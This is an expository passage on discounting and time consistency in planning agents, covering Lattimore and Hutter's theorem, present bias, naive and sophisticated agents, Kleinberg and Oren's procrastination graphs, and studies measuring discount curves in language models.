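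Lattimore and Hutter drop the assumption that only the delay matters and let an agent have a different set of weights at every age. They prove that its plans are stable in every possible world exactly when each later set of weights is a rescaled copy of the first over the steps that remain.

Half of the proof is easy, since multiplying all weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of any plans. The other half uses a world in which the agent chooses between one payoff at an earlier step and another at a later step. Suppose the agent's weights for these steps are 0.4 and 0.2 at first, and 0.3 and 0.2 at a later age. If the payoffs are 0.5 and 0.9, the agent first prefers the earlier payoff, by 0.20 to 0.18, and then prefers the later one, by 0.18 to 0.15. Whenever the ratio of the two weights changes, some pair of payoffs reverses the agent's preference in this way. A time-consistent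 agent must therefore keep the ratio between its weights for any two future steps fixed, so all these weights change by a common factor.

The theorem sorts the usual discounting rules:

| Rule | Weight of step t at age k | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date m | 1 before step m, then 0 | Yes, the weights never change |
| Sliding horizon of H steps | 1 if t − k is below H, otherwise 0 | No, steps go from weight 0 to weight 1 |
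| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No, nearby steps gain more than distant ones |
| Geometric | γᵗ⁻ᵏ | Yes, each step of age multiplies every remaining weight by 1/γ |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | Yes, the weights never change |

A discounting rule can use any weights and still be time-consistent, as long as the agent chooses them at the start and keeps them. Even a hyperbolic curve is time-consistent if the agent measures every delay from its first day instead of from today.

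Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a fixed lifetime for this reason. They attribute time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions.

An inconsistent rule doesn't cause trouble in every world. In the endless job-or-training problem, an agent with a sliding four-day horizon plans every morning to take the job, and does. But an agent that looks ten days ahead on the first day and only two days ahead from then on abandons its plan. It trains on the first day, intending to train again. On the second day, two days at the job are worth 1.0 and finishing the training is worth 0.9, so it takes the job and never returns to training. It receives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and so on, the sequence that no agent would choose deliberately.

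### The bottle that stays shut

Lattimore and Hutter show how bad the results can be with an example that has the same payoffs as the improving bottle, which is worth (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n years. An agent with a sliding horizon of two steps considers only this year and next year. At the start it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 next year, so it waits. A year later it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 next year, so it waits again. It always plans to open the bottle next year and never does, so it gets 0.

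Looking further ahead doesn't help. With a sliding horizon of 1,000 years, the agent always plans to open the bottle in 999 years.

A geometric agent does open it. Waiting from year n to year n + 1 is worthwhile only if

γ > 1 − 1/(n + 2)²

With γ = 0.9, this holds for n = 0 and n = 1 but not for n = 2, so the agent opens the bottle after two years. With γ = 0.99, both sides are equal at n = 8, so opening the bottle after eight years is as good as opening it after nine. The condition doesn't depend on when the agent made its plan, so the agent still agrees with the plan when the chosen year arrives. An agent with a fixed end date also opens the bottle, at the last opportunity.

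A chess program's fixed search depth is also a sliding horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think game-playing systems rarely show serious inconsistency, because most games don't reward endless postponement.

### When the weights are nearly consistent

A computer can't store geometric weights exactly, so rounding errors make its discounting slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small errors do little harm.

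For any two ages j and k, let D(j, k) be the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's two sets of weights, counting only steps that are still to come at both ages. Choose a step t late enough that the best original plan expects to collect at most ε from then on. Judged by the agent's first weights, the loss from all its later changes of mind is at most

ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)

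Suppose the weights are 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and rounding makes the sets of weights used at any two ages differ by at most 0.0001 in total. Less than 0.0003 of the weight lies at step 100 or later, so the loss is at most about 0.0003 + 100 × 0.0001, or roughly 0.01, out of a largest possible total of 9.

The bound also applies to an agent that uses these weights but ignores everything beyond a sliding horizon of 44 steps. By this bound, the agent loses at most about 2% of the largest possible total, twice the figure we get by comparing plans directly.

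The bound is useless for the agent with the bottle and the two-step horizon, because it grows by 1 each year as a new step goes from weight 0 to weight 1. Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss comes close to their bound, so it can't be improved much in general.

### Planning around later selves

Economists call an agent *sophisticated* if it anticipates that its weights will change and plans accordingly, and *naive* if it plans as though its later selves will share its present preferences.

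In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take 4 today and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 today and choose again tomorrow. Tomorrow it can take 3, or take 1 and then 3 the day after. On the first day, the agent gives the three days weights of 2, 1 and 2. On the second day, it gives the two remaining days weights of 3 and 1.

| Sequence | Value on the first day | Value of the rest on the second day |
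|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent takes the 1 because it expects to get the sequence worth 9. On the second day it changes its mind and takes the 3, so it ends up with a sequence worth only 5 by its first-day valuation. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4, which is worth 8.

It would do even better if it could commit in advance to the patient choice. It should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit of value, measured on its first-day scale, to do so. People make such commitments too, for example by putting money into savings plans that make withdrawals costly.

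When an agent has no way to commit to a plan, Lattimore and Hutter treat its successive selves as players in a game. Each self chooses one action and judges the result by its own weights. A plan is an equilibrium if no self can do better by changing only its own action, whatever has happened before. They prove that at least one equilibrium plan exists under assumptions that include finitely many actions and step utilities between 0 and 1.

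A sophisticated agent does open the bottle. With the two-step horizon, each self wants to wait if the next self will open the bottle, and to open it if the next self will wait. This gives two equilibria: in one, the selves in even-numbered years would open the bottle, and in the other, the selves in odd-numbered years would. The year-0 self prefers the second, in which it waits and gets 2/3 instead of 1/2.

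It isn't clear in general how the selves would settle on one equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent weights. They add that philosophers can dispute whether a rational agent should follow an equilibrium at all.

### How much present bias can cost

*Present bias* is a common simplification of hyperbolic discounting. The agent multiplies the value of the present step by a factor b above 1, and either weights later steps equally or discounts them geometrically.

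In the ten-day job-or-training problem with b = 2 and no other discounting, training today is worth 7.2. Taking the job today counts double, as 1.0, and starting to train tomorrow adds 6.3, for a total of 7.3. A naive agent therefore takes the job and plans to train tomorrow. The next morning, putting off training for another day is worth 6.4 and starting it is worth 6.3, so the agent takes the job again. It never trains and collects 5.0 in total, as little as a greedy agent, even though it plans through day ten every morning.

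A sophisticated agent knows that if it takes the job today, it will take it again tomorrow and start training only on the third day. Taking the job today is therefore worth 1.0 + 5.9 = 6.9, while training immediately is worth 7.2, so the agent trains immediately.

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, study naive agents with a model that covers many such stories. A task is a graph whose points are states of progress, and every link between points has a cost. The agent has to get from the start to the goal. At each point it picks the route that looks cheapest, takes one step, and then compares the remaining routes again. In their first example, the agent gives later costs half the weight of the present one, and routes B and C share their first step:

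| Route | Cost of each step | True total | As seen from the start | As seen after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets out on route B, switches to route C after one step, and pays 26, the most expensive total of the three.

The harm can be far greater when delay makes a task harder. Kleinberg and Oren build on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off posting a package for months. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort today and 50% more with each day of delay, and b = 2. Each day, doing the task tomorrow looks 25% easier than doing it now, because the effort rises by 50% but counts only half as much. If the agent can put the task off 20 times, it ends up spending 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, units of effort on a task that would have taken 1.

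In their model, the ratio of the agent's cost to the lowest possible cost can thus grow exponentially with the number of states. They prove that any graph where this happens must contain a large version of the package problem, a long chain of postponements with a path to the goal from every link.

Bounding the cost of each step limits the absolute loss, but the ratio can still be large. To keep every step's cost at or below 1, we can divide all the costs by 3,325. The task then costs 0.0003 on the first day and 1 on the last, so procrastination wastes less than 1 unit.

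Present bias can also make an agent abandon a task partway through. In another of their examples, a student must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two, and finishing the course is worth 16 units. She counts everything after the current week at half its value. She does nothing in the first week and plans to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week she decides to leave both projects for the last, because she counts the total effort as 5.5 if she waits and 6 if she does one now. In the third week the two projects take 9 units of effort and she counts the later reward as only 8, so she drops out. She would finish the course if the teacher required one project by the end of the second week. Such a deadline could never help a time-consistent agent, because it only removes options.

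Sophistication almost removes the problem when the agent is minimising costs. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that a sophisticated agent never incurs more than b times the lowest possible cost. In the package problem, the agent knows that if it waits today, it will wait tomorrow too and then incur a cost of 2.25. It acts now because the cost of doing so feels like only 2.

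However, an agent that underestimates its bias, believing its factor is lower than b, can do as badly as a naive agent. An agent that overestimates the factor, believing it to be b′, incurs at most b′ times the lowest cost.

When collecting rewards, though, a naive agent can do better than a sophisticated one. Suppose the agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 today and grows by half each day for 20 days. With b = 2, the self on day 19 would rather take the prize than wait one more day for 50% more. The self on day 18 foresees this and takes the prize that day instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so a sophisticated agent takes the prize on the first day and gets 1. A naive agent keeps expecting to wait until the end, so it doesn't take the prize until day 19, when it gets about 2,217.

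Kleinberg and colleagues prove that naive agents always collect at least 1/b of the best total, while sophisticated ones may collect an exponentially small fraction of it. Knowing about its bias therefore doesn't protect an agent as removing the bias would. Commitment can help here too, since the agent would get 3,325 if it could rule out collecting the prize early. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that removing a small share of the options is enough to greatly improve the worst case in any problem of this kind.

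### A defence of hyperbolic weights

Not everyone regards hyperbolic discounting as a mistake. In 1998, the biologist Peter Sozou pointed out that it can follow from uncertainty about risk. Suppose a promised reward may disappear at a constant rate λ, so that it is still available after t days with probability e^(−λt). If the agent knows λ, it should discount geometrically. If it doesn't, it should average over the possible values. When the probability density of λ is e^(−λ/κ)/κ, the average is

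∫ e^(−λt) × e^(−λ/κ)/κ dλ = 1/(1 + κt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic function. Distant rewards keep more weight than they would under a geometric curve, because a reward that has lasted a long time is probably safe.

The argument justifies the shape of the curve on the first day, but not the change of mind. If both payments are still on offer after 30 days, the agent has evidence that the risk is low. With κ = 0.2, the chance that the larger payment survives one more day is now (1 + 0.2 × 30)/(1 + 0.2 × 31), or about 0.972. The 110 dollars are worth about 107, so the agent still waits for them. In terms of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, its weights are now a rescaled copy of the originals. It would take the 100 dollars only if it forgot what it had learned and restarted the curve.

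An agent with Sozou's uncertainty would say today that it prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, and 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, yet it would never abandon a plan. An experimenter who asks both questions on the same day can find a hyperbolic curve, but must wait and ask again to show time inconsistency.

### How language models discount

Researchers have begun to measure discounting in language models, usually with questions about money. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a delayed amount, which ranged from 0.5 to 30 times as much and came 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the amount that a model values as highly as $1,000 now. They then fitted a geometric and a hyperbolic function to the resulting discount curve. The hyperbolic function closely matched GPT-4o's curve. Across models, the hyperbolic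 fit improved with model size, while the geometric fit got worse.

The main analysis excluded models without consistent curves, so the result describes only models with a clear pattern. The paper also concludes that larger models place considerable weight on future value. That doesn't follow from the curve's shape alone, because a steep hyperbola can give less weight to a payment in five years than a geometric curve with a low discount rate does.

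*EconEvals* (2025) reports a different test on 16 models. Each model chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers repeated every question 20 times, swapping the order of the answers half the time, and estimated the single yearly interest rate that best fit each model's choices. The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect agreement with one rate, every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.8, and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

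These choices look closer to geometric discounting than the curves in *Utility Engineering* do. But a model choosing on behalf of a user may be applying an ordinary interest rate, which needn't reflect its own preferences. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more impatient over one month than over longer delays, as a hyperbolic discounter would be, though the researchers note that a model expecting a fixed cost of switching would show the same pattern.

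Other results make it doubtful that the models' answers reflect a stable preference. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compares seven models with people in 53 countries. Most of the models were at the patient end of the range, but four gave answers that implied a later reward is worth more than the same reward now. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested didn't respond to longer delays and higher premiums in the way consistent discounting requires.

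Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates in language models three to eight times lower than those of people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient. They also gave 30 models a deadline of one to five years and a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time.

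Language models' training data also includes descriptions of these experiments. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gives sample answers that explain switching between an earlier and a later payment by referring to what humans tend to do, and one of them mentions hyperbolic discounting by name. A model whose choices fit a hyperbolic curve may therefore be partly imitating the human subjects described in textbooks.

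Answers to such questions may not predict what a model does in a longer task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that standard tests of the weight models give to themselves, others, equality and the environment didn't consistently predict their choices in games with several rounds. The tests didn't cover patience, but the paper's mathematical model of the games uses the player's moves to estimate both a discount factor and how often the player looks only one step ahead.

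To test time consistency directly, an experimenter would have a model make a plan, let part of the delay pass within the task, and then offer the model the same choice again. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up closer to this, which measures how many simulated minutes a model keeps waiting during a multi-turn conversation.
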